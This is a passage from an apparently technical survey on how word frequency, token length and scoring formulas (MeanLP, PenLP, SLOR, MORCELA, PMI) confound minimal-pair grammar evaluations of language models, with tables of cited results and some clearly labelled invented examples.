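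This rules out the idea that the models' overall scores depend mainly on familiar combinations of content words. But it doesn't test the proposed traps in agreement. In the example above, "sergeants" is not the subject of "have", so a search for grammatically linked content words would miss that sequence.

### How rare is rare for a model?

White and Arase took their word frequencies from *wordfreq*, a general word list, not from the models' training data. The fall in log-probability shows that the models give rarer words a lower probability, but it doesn't show how often each word appeared in training. A word at the bottom of the benchmark's range, with a Zipf value of 1.2, would occur about 16,000 times in a trillion words of similar text. This is far more than the 10 to 100 examples that BERT seemed to need to learn whether a verb form is singular or plural. The models may therefore be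 robust only because their training text was large enough to include many examples of even the benchmark's rarest words.

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing 16 smaller models on words whose frequency was counted in the models' own training data. In the agreement tests, accuracy was lower for word forms that never occurred in the training text than for the most frequent words, by 12.6 points for models trained on 10 million words and by 7.9 points for models trained on 100 million. In tests where the wrong word didn't fit the meaning of the sentence, accuracy fell by about 30 points from the most frequent words to the least frequent at both training sizes, even though every word had occurred at least once. Truly rare words therefore reduce accuracy on agreement, but much less than they reduce accuracy on word meaning.

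Algayres and colleagues also show why a test needs both versions of a contrast. They paired "The strategist analyzes" with "The strategists analyzes", and "The strategists analyze" with "The strategist analyze". The noun changes in each pair, so its frequency doesn't cancel out within a pair, but a preference for the more common noun form helps in one pair and hurts in the other. With both pairs, agreement accuracy in the models trained on 10 million words rose with word frequency, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. With only one pair from each set, the correlation was −0.18, which hid the effect of frequency.

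## Does it matter if one sentence is longer or splits into more tokens?

Rare words often split into several tokens, so two sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. A token's log-probability is never above 0, so each additional token lowers the sentence's total or, if the model was certain of that token, leaves it unchanged. A grammatical sentence with more tokens than its partner can therefore get a lower total for a reason that has little to do with grammar.

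BLiMP's authors kept the number of words equal within each pair. Ueda, Mita and colleagues (2024), in *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets*, show why this isn't enough with the pair "That ice vaporized" and "That ice resembles". The second sentence is ungrammatical because "resembles" needs an object. Their tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits "vaporized" into "vapor" and "ized" but keeps "resembles" whole. With the full stop, that makes five tokens against four. These are the log-probabilities:

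| Part of the sentence | "That ice vaporized." | "That ice resembles." | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| That | −6.0 | −6.0 | 0 |
| ice | −10.1 | −10.1 | 0 |
| Verb | −9.8 and −5.3 | −10.6 | −4.5 |
| Full stop | −4.9 | −7.9 | +3.0 |
| Whole sentence | −36.0 | −34.5 | −1.5 |

(The parts differ slightly from the totals because of rounding.) The full stop is about 20 times as probable after "vaporized" as after "resembles", as we would expect if the model has learned that "resembles" needs an object. But the log probability of "vaporized" is 4.5 lower than that of "resembles", so the ungrammatical sentence gets the higher total probability. The first piece of the verb, "vapor", is more probable than "resembles", but the second piece makes the whole verb less probable.

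### Accuracy when the lengths differ

To measure how much this matters, Ueda and colleagues regenerated BLiMP with a corrected vocabulary and kept the 31 contrasts in which at least one pair had unequal token counts. With GPT-2's tokenizer, 28% of these 31,000 pairs were unequal. They then split the pairs by which sentence had more tokens. If token length didn't matter, accuracy should be about the same in all three groups. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2-medium:

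| Contrast | Equal length | Grammatical sentence longer | Grammatical sentence shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive (first of two types) | 93.3% | 61.3% | 99.3% |
| Verbs that can drop their object | 59.0% | 15.2% | 82.3% |
| Irregular past participles | 94.0% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Determiner and regular noun | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Determiner and irregular noun | 96.7% | 68.4% | 100% |
| Subject with regular plural and verb, type 1 | 97.4% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
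| Subject with regular plural and verb, type 2 | 93.0% | 60.0% | 100% |

All but a few contrasts show the same pattern. The effect is strongest when the grammatical sentence is more than two tokens longer. Ueda and colleagues don't report how many pairs are in each group for each contrast, so some of the most extreme percentages may come from very few pairs.

The same length bias appeared in two datasets that don't test grammar. One, CrowS-Pairs, measures social bias by comparing a stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. In its main subset, GPT-2-medium preferred the stereotypical sentence in 60.7% of pairs with equal lengths, 27.7% when that sentence was longer and 89.3% when it was shorter. The choice of tokenizer could therefore affect whether a model looks biased.

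### Is it the split or the rare word?

Ueda and colleagues attribute these differences to token length, partly because the differences appear in so many contrasts. But in every contrast, tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones, so the sentences with more tokens also tend to contain rarer words. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of token length from that of word rarity.

A model that had learned the probabilities of text perfectly would give "vaporized" the same probability whether it was one token or split into "vapor" and "ized". The probability of "vapor" covers every word that begins with this piece, and multiplying by the probability of "ized" narrows it down to one of them. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* and measure how far real models depart from it.

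Lesci and colleagues made use of how common tokenizers build a vocabulary, which is by adding strings one at a time, in an order based largely on how often their parts occur together, until they reach a preset size such as 32,000. The strings just before and just after the cut-off are similar, except that the earlier ones are single tokens and the later ones are split in two. A sudden drop in log-probability at the cut-off therefore estimates how much the split itself lowers it. To measure the drop, the researchers fitted a line through about 5,000 strings around the cut-off.

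In a model with 57 million parameters, splitting a string into more tokens lowered the average log-probability from −7.72 to −10.60, a drop of 2.88 that made the string about 17 times less probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the drop was about 1, which made a string 2.7 times less probable. The effect didn't shrink during training, and it was about the same with 340 million parameters as with 850 million. Lesci and colleagues tested only fairly small models trained on English, so the effect in today's largest models could be different.

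A penalty of 1 can decide a pair with a small margin, but it would not quite explain the failure on "That ice vaporized", where the margin was −1.5. If splitting lowered the sentence's score by about 1, the grammatical sentence would still lose by about 0.5 without the split, presumably because "vaporized" is a rare word in this context. Token count and word frequency are thus separate confounds, though they usually favor the same sentence.

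### Pairs that differ in one inflection

If "play" and "plays" are both single tokens, the captions ending in "play soccer" and "plays soccer" have the same number of tokens, so length is not a problem. This is likely for common verbs, but the BLiMP results show that we can't assume it for every word, even when two forms differ only in their ending.

In their study of the PolyPythia models, Michaelov and Arnett separately analysed verbs whose singular form is two tokens and whose plural form is one, such as "admires" and "admire". The extra token always counts against the singular verb, so it lowers accuracy for singular subjects and raises it for plural ones. Overall accuracy may hardly change, but the difference in recall between the two verb forms grows, which lowers macro-F1.

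As with verbs whose forms were both single tokens, the models at first preferred the plural whatever the subject. Token length can't fully explain this, because the plural is also more common ("admire" occurs nine times as often as "admires" in the training text). But with the split verbs, the preference appeared sooner and the models generally took longer to adjust to the noun before the verb. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the adjustment took longer because a model has to look back two tokens to the noun when predicting the second piece of "admires", rather than one token when predicting a single-token verb.

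Scoring the whole sentence avoids the error that makes "smile" always score higher than "smiles" in a naive single-word comparison, but it doesn't remove the penalty for splitting a word into more tokens. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the naive word probabilities can add up to more than 1.

The simplest precaution for agreement tests is to use only verbs whose two forms have the same number of tokens. If that isn't possible, each verb should appear equally often with singular and plural subjects. A fixed penalty for the longer form then cancels out in the average margin, as does a difference in frequency between the two forms, but the penalty can still change which pairs the model gets right.

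### Masked models need a different score

BERT and other masked models predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, so the chain rule can't give the probability of a sentence. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood from *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). A program hides each token in turn, records the log-probability the model gives it, and adds up the results:

PLL(S) = Σₜ log P(sₜ | all the other tokens of S)

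This score is not the logarithm of a true sentence probability, because the model uses the same connections between words more than once. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", it uses "keys" to help predict "are" and also uses "are" to help predict "keys". Since the verb differs between the two sentences of a minimal pair, the scores for the words before it no longer cancel exactly.

Words that split into several tokens cause a further problem. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) illustrates it with "souvenir", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the program hides only "so", the model still receives "uven" and "ir", which make the missing piece easy to predict. The same is true of the other two pieces, so the word gets a much higher score than it should. This effect is the opposite of the usual bias, and on the paper's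 main test sentences, longer sentences even tended to score higher than shorter ones.

Their solution is to hide the later pieces of the same word as well. The model then predicts "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", "uven" with only "so" visible, and "ir" with both earlier pieces visible. They also tried hiding the whole word at every step, but this penalized split words too heavily. BLiMP accuracy changed only slightly:

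| Model | Original score | Later pieces hidden | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT (large) | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa (base) | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

The corrected score is still in use, for example in *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about Goan identity groups in English and Konkani. The correction removes the inflated scores but not the ordinary preference for shorter sentences. When Ueda and colleagues used it for BERT, accuracy on the first passive contrast still fell from 90.4% when the sentences were equally long to 54.5% when the grammatical one was longer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.4%, and they leave open why the models differ.

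### Dividing by length

An obvious remedy is to divide a sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens, n. This gives the average per token, or MeanLP. Two other formulas make a weaker correction:

MeanLP = log P / n

PenLP = log P / ((n + 5) / 6)^0.8

sub-linear score = log P / n^α, with α between 0 and 1

The sub-linear score comes from *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It equals the plain log-probability at α = 0 and MeanLP at α = 1.

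For the pair about ice, the formulas give these results. The last column shows how far the five-token sentence's log-probability could fall below the four-token sentence's before the five-token sentence lost the comparison.

| Score | "That ice vaporized." | "That ice resembles." | Allowance for the extra token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −36.0 | −34.5 | 0 |
| MeanLP | −7.2 | −8.6 | 8.6 |
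| PenLP | −23.9 | −24.9 | 3.0 |
| Sub-linear, α = 0.5 | −16.1 | −17.3 | 4.1 |

All three corrections give the grammatical sentence the higher score. But for each extra token, MeanLP offsets the average surprisal (negative log probability) of a token in the shorter sentence, and the second piece of a word is usually easier to predict than an average token. (Here "ized" had a surprisal of 5.3.) MeanLP therefore tends to favour the longer sentence. In the sub-linear score, α is roughly the fraction of an average token's surprisal that the formula offsets for each extra token.

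Michaelov and Arnett found an extreme case of this overcorrection. When they divided each verb's log-probability by its number of tokens, the two-token singular always beat the one-token plural after the early stages of training, so a model scored this way would get every singular subject right and every plural subject wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after a plural subject "admire" has a log-probability of −8, and the two tokens of "admires" have −11 and −1. The sum correctly favours "admire" (−8 against −12), but the average favours "admires" (−6 against −8).

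Dividing by length can also make a model seem to have learned a rule when it hasn't. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested them on pairs like "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore". The grammatical sentence is longer because it contains the negation that "anymore" needs. Accuracy was 86% with plain log-probabilities and 99% with MeanLP, which divides by length. But MeanLP also raised the scores of control models whose training text contained no sentences of this kind, so the higher figure isn't better evidence that a model learned the rule.

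On pairs like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", MeanLP instead lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 62.1%. Sindlinger and colleagues' vocabulary split "himself" into two tokens but kept the other reflexive pronouns as one, so both scores were biased. They used the plain log-probability for their main results.

Ueda and colleagues similarly found that with MeanLP, accuracy on BLiMP still depended on the difference in length between the two sentences. PenLP gave fairly steady accuracy on BLiMP and CrowS-Pairs, but not on COMPS, a dataset that tests whether models associate objects with the right properties. They concluded that dividing by length doesn't solve the problem. MeanLP is still common, and *CxMP* (2026) and *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) both use it to score minimal pairs.

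### Replace the pairs or correct the scores?

Ueda and colleagues instead recommend giving both sentences the same number of tokens. They wrote a program that generates a pair and compares the sentences' token counts using the tokenizer of every model in the comparison. If the counts differ for any model, the program replaces the contrasting words in the ungrammatical sentence and tries again, up to ten times. If it can't find a match, it discards the pair. They call the result FairBLiMP.

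This changed some comparisons between models a lot. The "inchoative" contrast tests which verbs can describe a change without naming its cause, as in "The ice melted". On the original pairs, RoBERTa scored 76.2% and BERT 59.8%, the lowest of four models. On FairBLiMP, RoBERTa scored 76.4% and BERT 73.3%, the second highest. Most of BERT's apparent weakness on this contrast came from the original pairs rather than from its grammar. On the more sensitive of the two regular agreement contrasts, GPT-2's score rose from 91.4% to 96.5%.

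New words can also make a test easier or harder in other ways. On a contrast about verbs that need a living subject, all four models did worse on FairBLiMP, and GPT-2 fell from 82.9% to 67.1%. Removing a bias against longer grammatical sentences can't be the only reason for drops like these. Matching token lengths probably also removes many rare words, since those are the ones that split into several tokens.

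Another drawback is that the test set depends on which models a study compares. Adding a model with a new tokenizer means generating the pairs again, so scores from different studies are no longer directly comparable. The sentences in some pairs can't have equal lengths, because the rule being tested is about a missing or additional word. Liu and colleagues therefore reject filtering and prefer to correct the scores.

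Their benchmark, ZhoBLiMP, has 118 Chinese contrasts with 300 pairs each and doesn't control length. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used MeanLP as their only score in an earlier version of the work, *ZhoBLiMP*. In 2026 they compared several formulas, using three models that differed only in their tokenizers. The first three columns of results are for one of these models, whose tokenizer gave unequal lengths in 42% of pairs. The last two are averages over all three models. The length gap is the average absolute difference between accuracy on unequal-length pairs and accuracy on equal-length pairs.

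| Score | Equal length | Grammatical longer | Grammatical shorter | Overall accuracy | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 88.2% | 60.8% | 95.6% | 83.4% | 19.7 |
| MeanLP | 88.2% | 96.8% | 66.2% | 82.6% | 16.3 |
| PenLP | 88.2% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 85.5% | 3.4 |
| Sub-linear, α = 0.5 | 88.2% | 81.6% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 3.9 |

MeanLP reversed the bias, while the two weaker corrections removed most of it. PenLP did slightly better than the new formula, but Liu and colleagues prefer the new one because it is simpler. They also tested SLOR and MORCELA, which adjust for word frequency too. The choice of formula affects how models compare with people, who agreed with the intended answers 94.6% of the time. The best Chinese model scored 85.4% with MeanLP, 88.4% with plain log-probability and 90.0% with the sub-linear score, so switching from MeanLP to the sub-linear score halved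 the gap between the model and people.

The first of two problems with this solution is that the best value of α depends on the language or the test set. It was between 0.4 and 0.6 for Chinese across 20 models of different sizes and amounts of training, but between 0.2 and 0.4 for BLiMP and 1.0 for a Dutch benchmark. A researcher therefore has to choose α using the same kind of data that the score is supposed to evaluate.

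Second, a small length gap is a good target only if the three groups of pairs are equally difficult. Liu and colleagues dropped the equal-length rule partly to include contrasts such as ellipsis, the omission of words that the listener can infer. Ellipsis was very hard, and the best Chinese model scored only 49% on it even with the sub-linear score. If unequal pairs contain more of the hard contrasts, even an unbiased score should show a gap, and a formula that removes it overcorrects.

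For agreement, matching the number of tokens is safer, since many verbs have two forms of equal length. A formula that corrects for length is more useful for contrasts that require an extra word. In both cases, it helps to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the grammatical sentence is longer than, shorter than or the same length as the ungrammatical one, because this shows the length bias without assuming its size.

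### Languages with longer words

Turkish is a harder test for tokenizers because it builds words from many parts. For example, "elmalarıma" ("to my apples") consists of "elma" (apple), "lar" (plural), "ım" (my) and "a" (to). In *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language Models*, Başar and Bisazza (2026) tested five models on a benchmark of 16,000 Turkish pairs. For each model, they estimated how the margin depended on the difference in length between the two sentences, measured in characters, words, tokens and morphemes (the meaningful parts of words).

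With the number of characters held constant, additional tokens in the grammatical sentence went with a smaller margin in only one model, Goldfish. They went with a larger margin in Qwen 2.5 and made almost no difference in the other three models. But all four left-to-right models had smaller margins when the grammatical sentence had more characters, so the token results don't show that length is harmless in Turkish. Together, the four kinds of length explained only 11% to 22% of the variation in margins, so most of that variation had other causes.

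The tokenizers may partly explain the difference between Goldfish and Qwen. On 400 Turkish words, Goldfish's tokenizer usually produced fewer pieces than the word had morphemes, while Qwen's produced more in 54% of cases. But the tokenizer of BERTurk, a masked model, behaved much like Goldfish's, and BERTurk showed almost no effect of token count. Goldfish's tokenizer also followed the morphemes most closely of the five, yet Goldfish was one of the two weakest models, so following morphemes closely didn't guarantee a good score.

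Başar and Bisazza also found that some endings were correct more often than their alternatives, so a model could raise its score by always preferring them. They rebalanced six groups of contrasts so that each ending was correct in half of the pairs. Accuracy fell by about 3 points for Qwen 2.5 and for cosmosGPT, a Turkish model, though only cosmosGPT's drop was statistically significant. Accuracy changed by less than 1 point for the other three models.

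### Short test sentences

Length can also affect a score when the two sentences in each pair are equally long, because short sentences may be easier in general. Daultani, Vázquez Martínez and Okazaki (2024), in *Acceptability Evaluation of Naturally Written Sentences*, found that common acceptability test sets overrepresent sentences of five to eight words relative to ordinary writing, which raises models' scores. When they adjusted the sets to match the sentence lengths of ordinary writing, performance fell by up to 48 points on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 100 for perfect ones.

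That coefficient measures how well a model sorts sentences into acceptable and unacceptable, so we can't infer from the result how far accuracy on minimal pairs would fall. But the result suggests that high scores on the short, generated sentences of a benchmark like BLiMP may not carry over to the longer sentences that people write.

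## Can a formula correct for frequency and length?

The best-known formula that corrects for both is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio. It compares a sentence's log-probability with the value we would expect from the frequencies of its tokens alone:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability under the model and ℓ is its number of tokens. The unigram log-probability, u, is the sum of the tokens' log unigram probabilities. A rare word lowers both p and u, so subtracting u from p removes much of its effect. This brings the scores of sentences like "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" closer together.

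Each token adds log [P(token | context) / P(token)] to p − u. The ratio in brackets is how many times more probable the token is in its context than overall. SLOR is the average of these logarithms over the sentence's tokens.

### From corrupted sentences to human ratings

The measure comes from *Large-Scale Syntactic Language Modeling with Treelets* (Pauls and Klein, 2012), which used it to tell ordinary sentences from corrupted ones. In one test, a script corrupted newspaper sentences by inserting, deleting or misspelling a word. The original scored higher than its corrupted version in 94.5% of pairs, but when a fixed score threshold was used instead, only 65.5% of the sentences were correctly classified as original or corrupted.

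Lau and colleagues adopted SLOR for a different purpose, to predict how people rate individual sentences. They produced sentences of varying quality by machine-translating ordinary ones into another language and back, and also used 133 examples written by linguists. The table shows how well scores from a recurrent neural network trained on Wikipedia correlate with average human ratings. The last row shows how well one person's ratings matched the average of the others', estimated in two ways.

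| Score | English Wikipedia sentences | German Wikipedia sentences | Linguists' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| p / ℓ | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| p − u | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| SLOR | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| One person | 0.74–0.78 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.73–0.78 |

On the English translations, subtracting u without dividing by length did worse than no correction. This is likely because most tokens are more probable in context than overall, so p − u tends to grow with each token and favours long sentences. On the linguists' examples, SLOR did worse than the plain log-probability. Those examples are short and often contain a single error, so they resemble minimal-pair benchmark items more than the translated sentences do.

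SLOR was also no longer the best score for newer models. In *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) compared scores on 250 sentences. For an LSTM, SLOR correlated with human ratings at 0.53 and PenLP, which corrects only for length, at 0.42. For GPT-2, SLOR correlated at 0.38 and PenLP at 0.56. Lappin (2026) notes in a review, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, that PenLP was also best for the bidirectional models BERT and XLNet.

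Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, found that SLOR did worse on sentences from learners' essays than subtracting the unigram log-probability without dividing by sentence length. But they first rescaled the log-probabilities and adjusted them for spelling mistakes, so their result is weak evidence about the standard formula.

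### Fitting the correction to the ratings

SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced it with a formula whose strength depends on the model:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

The coefficient β sets how much of the unigram log-probability to subtract, and γ adjusts the correction for length. SLOR is the special case with β = 1 and γ = 0. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated β and γ by linear regression on human ratings and measured the correlations on held-out sentences.

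The researchers tested models from two families, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and OPT (up to 30 billion), on 1,450 English sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The sentences came in pairs of equal plausibility, but the analysis treated each one separately. When the researchers split each sentence's raters into two random groups, the groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.860, which serves as a ceiling for the models.

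MORCELA raised the correlation by up to 0.33 over the plain log-probability and up to 0.17 over SLOR. For the largest Pythia model, this means roughly 0.33 for the plain log-probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA. These are some of the fitted values:

| Model | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.89 | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.70 | 11.6 | 0.65 |
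| Pythia 12B | 0.65 | 11.6 | 0.66 |
| OPT 125M | 0.74 | 13.4 | 0.61 |
| OPT 30B | 0.61 | 14.2 | 0.65 |

Every β is below 1, so SLOR subtracts too much for word frequency. Every γ is positive, which raises the scores of short sentences most, so dividing by length also overcorrects. SLOR generally overcorrects for frequency more in larger models. Tjuatja and colleagues think this is because larger models use context better. The name of a chemical compound is rare overall but not in a scientific article, and a model that has learned this gives it a reasonable probability there without correction. They checked this on about 100 million tokens of text and found that the Pythia models that predicted rare tokens better generally had a lower β.

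Most of the improvement came from γ. For the largest Pythia model, fitting γ alone gave 74% of the full formula's reduction in squared error relative to SLOR, while fitting β alone gave 4%.

### What remains within a pair

Suppose the two sentences of a minimal pair have the same number of tokens. With + for the grammatical sentence and − for the ungrammatical one, the difference between their MORCELA scores is

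[(p⁺ − βu⁺ + γ) − (p⁻ − βu⁻ + γ)] / ℓ = [(p⁺ − p⁻) − β(u⁺ − u⁻)] / ℓ

The γ terms cancel, so the parameter that helped most with ratings has no effect here. Dividing by ℓ makes the difference smaller but can't change its sign, so it can't change which sentence wins. What remains is the ordinary margin, p⁺ − p⁻, minus β times the difference in unigram log-probability. The shared tokens cancel in that difference too. If only the verb differs, the grammatical sentence wins when

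margin > β × log [P(v⁺) / P(v⁻)]

If the two sentences contain the same tokens in a different order, the right-hand side is zero and the formula changes nothing.

The example pair is "The dog near the trees avoids people" and the same sentence with "avoid". The numbers in the table are invented. Each sentence has seven tokens, and "people" is equally probable after either verb form.

| | "avoids" | "avoid" | Difference |
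|---|---|---|---|
| Verb's probability in context | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | |
| Verb's unigram probability | 0.000002 | 0.00004 | |
| p, whole sentence | −37.8 | −36.9 | −0.9 |
| u, whole sentence | −58.1 | −55.1 | −3.0 |
| p / ℓ | −5.40 | −5.27 | −0.13 |
| SLOR | 2.90 | 2.60 | +0.30 |

The plain log-probability is higher for "avoid", the wrong form, and dividing by length doesn't help. SLOR is higher for "avoids", because the context makes "avoids" 200 times as probable as it is overall and "avoid" only 25 times. In the earlier formula from Bayes' theorem, SLOR removes the difference in the verbs' overall frequency and keeps only the evidence from the context. A smaller β leaves part of the frequency difference, but in this example any β above about 0.31 is enough to give "avoids" the higher score.

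### When the correction removes knowledge

With a plural subject, the grammatical sentence is "The dogs near the tree avoid people". Suppose the model gives "avoid" a probability of 0.0020 and "avoids" 0.0002. The plain log-probability is higher for the correct form, which is ten times as probable. But "avoid" is 20 times as common overall, so SLOR's frequency correction more than cancels that advantage, and "avoids" gets the higher score.

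This mistake comes from the correction rather than the model. The overall frequency of "avoid" includes its uses as an infinitive. Even if a model has already used the context to discount those uses, SLOR still penalises "avoid" for them. "Avoids" occurs only as a present-tense verb, so any context that requires such a verb greatly raises its probability, even if the subject is plural. SLOR is therefore likely to favour the "-s" form of regular English verbs. A fairer baseline would count only the present-tense uses of each form.

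The two examples together show what a correction does to a balanced test:

| Score | Margin, singular subject | Margin, plural subject | Average | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-probability | −0.92 | +2.30 | +0.69 | 1 of 2 |
| Numerator of SLOR (β = 1) | +2.08 | −0.69 | +0.69 | 1 of 2 |
| Numerator of MORCELA (β = 0.65) | +1.03 | +0.36 | +0.69 | 2 of 2 |

The correction doesn't change the average margin, because frequency cancels in it. SLOR only moves the error from the singular pair to the plural pair. Any β between about 0.31 and 0.77 would get both pairs right, so a researcher who chose β to maximize accuracy would be using the answers to improve the score.

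A correction can also remove evidence that a form is wrong when the form is rare for that reason. Consider "The vase was broken" and "The vase was breaked", with each verb form as one token. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the context makes "broken" 500 times as probable as it is overall and "breaked" 1,000 times, though "breaked" remains extremely improbable. SLOR would favour "breaked" because it corrects for the word's rarity, which is the model's main evidence against it.

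Whether this is a fault depends on the claim being tested. The plain log-probability directly measures whether the model prefers the grammatical form. But a success that comes from word frequency alone is no evidence that the model uses the context to choose the form, so subtracting the frequency makes sense when testing that claim.

Correction is most justified when an experiment itself changes how often words occur. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) compares models trained on different versions of a corpus and uses SLOR so that changes in word frequency can't explain the differences between them. Correction is also reasonable when sentences are poorly matched. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) uses it for sentences that differ in both context and continuation, and *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) uses it to measure how a grammatical change affects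 a sentence's score.

### Why β from ratings may not suit pairs

A fitted β avoids the error in the plural example, but it may still be the wrong value for pairs. The regression estimates how ratings vary with the average rarity of all the words in a sentence. The sentences in an agreement pair differ in frequency only in the form of one verb, and the regression doesn't examine such differences separately. The regression also estimates β together with γ, which then disappears from the comparison.

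Ratings also reflect more than grammar. If people give slightly lower ratings to sentences with unfamiliar words, a formula that predicts ratings well must keep some of the effect of word frequency, which lowers β. A test of grammar should remove this effect, so it would be more suitable to fit β to differences in ratings within pairs, using pairs outside the test.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested only English, and they expect the exact values to change with larger and more varied data. They also point out that researchers can strictly control length and frequency when they construct minimal pairs. For agreement, this could mean choosing verbs whose two forms are about equally common, which makes the correction unnecessary.

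Corrections may matter less when people choose between two sentences than when they rate each sentence separately. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) reports that adding token counts improved predictions of which sentence people preferred by only 0.95% on average and didn't change the ranking of the models. That analysis corrected only for length, so it doesn't show how much correcting for frequency would matter.

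### Estimating token frequencies

To calculate u, we need to know how often each token occurred in the model's training text. This is simple for Pythia, whose training text is public, and for models that researchers train themselves. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* takes its frequencies from the models' own corpora, split with the same tokenizer. Many other models have closed training data, and researchers have to use a substitute:

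- **Reconstructed text.** In their 2020 comparison, Lau and colleagues used a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. For XLNet they combined three collections, although its real training text also included other news and web pages.
- **Other text.** *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) takes word frequencies for GPT-2 and OPT from English Wikipedia. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* counts tokens in part of an open collection of web pages.
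- **The model's own output.** Tjuatja and colleagues had the largest OPT model generate many short texts and averaged the probability it gave each token at each position. They proved that this correctly estimates token frequencies in the generated text, but they had to assume that the training text is similar. The generated texts were only 34 tokens long, so the estimates may partly reflect how documents begin.

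For an equal-length pair that differs only in the verb, the correction depends only on the ratio of the two forms' frequencies. If the estimate of that ratio is wrong by a factor of two, SLOR's numerator shifts by ln 2, or 0.69, which can change which sentence scores higher in a close pair. Such errors are most likely for rare forms, where the correction tends to be largest. Encyclopedia articles also contain few sentences with "I" or "you", so counts from them may understate how common "avoid" is relative to "avoids" in a model's training text.

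Words that split into several tokens add another error, because the unigram calculation treats the pieces as independent. If "vapor" makes up one in 100,000 tokens and "ized" one in 10,000, the calculation gives "vaporized" a probability of one in a billion. The word's actual probability may be far higher, because "ized" is much more likely after "vapor" than elsewhere. Subtracting the logarithm of the underestimated probability makes the word's corrected score too high.

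## How much of the preference comes from the image?

SLOR uses word frequencies as its baseline. For a caption, another useful baseline is the probability that the same caption would have without its picture. If s is the caption and v the picture, then

log P(s | v) = log P(s) + log [P(s | v) / P(s)]

The last term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the caption and the picture, or how much the picture raises the caption's log-probability. Subtracting this equation for the ungrammatical caption s⁻ from the one for the grammatical caption s⁺ gives

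margin = [log P(s⁺) − log P(s⁻)] + [PMI(s⁺, v) − PMI(s⁻, v)]

The first bracket is the preference from the text alone, and the second is what the picture adds. By Bayes' theorem, the second bracket equals log [P(v | s⁺) / P(v | s⁻)], so it is positive if the picture is more likely given the grammatical caption than given the ungrammatical one.

An example minimal pair is "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer" and the same sentence with "plays". The probabilities in this example are invented, and "soccer" is equally probable after both verb forms.

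| | "play" | "plays" | Difference in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the picture | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.69 |
| Probability with the picture | 0.09 | 0.03 | +1.10 |
| PMI | +0.81 | −0.98 | +1.79 |

Without the picture, this model would give the wrong form the higher probability. The picture adds 1.79 to the margin, raising it to 1.10 in favor of the correct form. Another model could reach the same margin from the text alone, and both models would be counted as correct when accuracy is calculated.

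The words "two red rectangles" already determine which verb form is right, so a model that has learned the rule doesn't need the picture, and the second model isn't worse at grammar. In a test of grammar, knowledge of the rule should appear in the part of the preference that comes from the text. Researchers who study how well models match captions to pictures often call this part "language bias" and try to remove it.

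### Choosing correctly without the picture

A captioning model also learns which captions are likely regardless of the picture. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how well a model can choose captions from this knowledge alone. They gave the captioning model BLIP one correct caption and one or more wrong ones for each picture, and counted the caption with the highest average log-probability per token as its choice. Then they replaced the picture with random noise. They also tried subtracting the part of the score that comes from the text alone.

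| Wrong captions | Chance | Noise | Right picture | Right picture, text part subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words (ARO-Flickr) | 20% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 44.5% |
| A word replaced (SugarCrepe) | 50% | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% |
| Words swapped (SugarCrepe) | 50% | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| Something added (SugarCrepe) | 50% | 70.9% | 91.0% | 85.9% |

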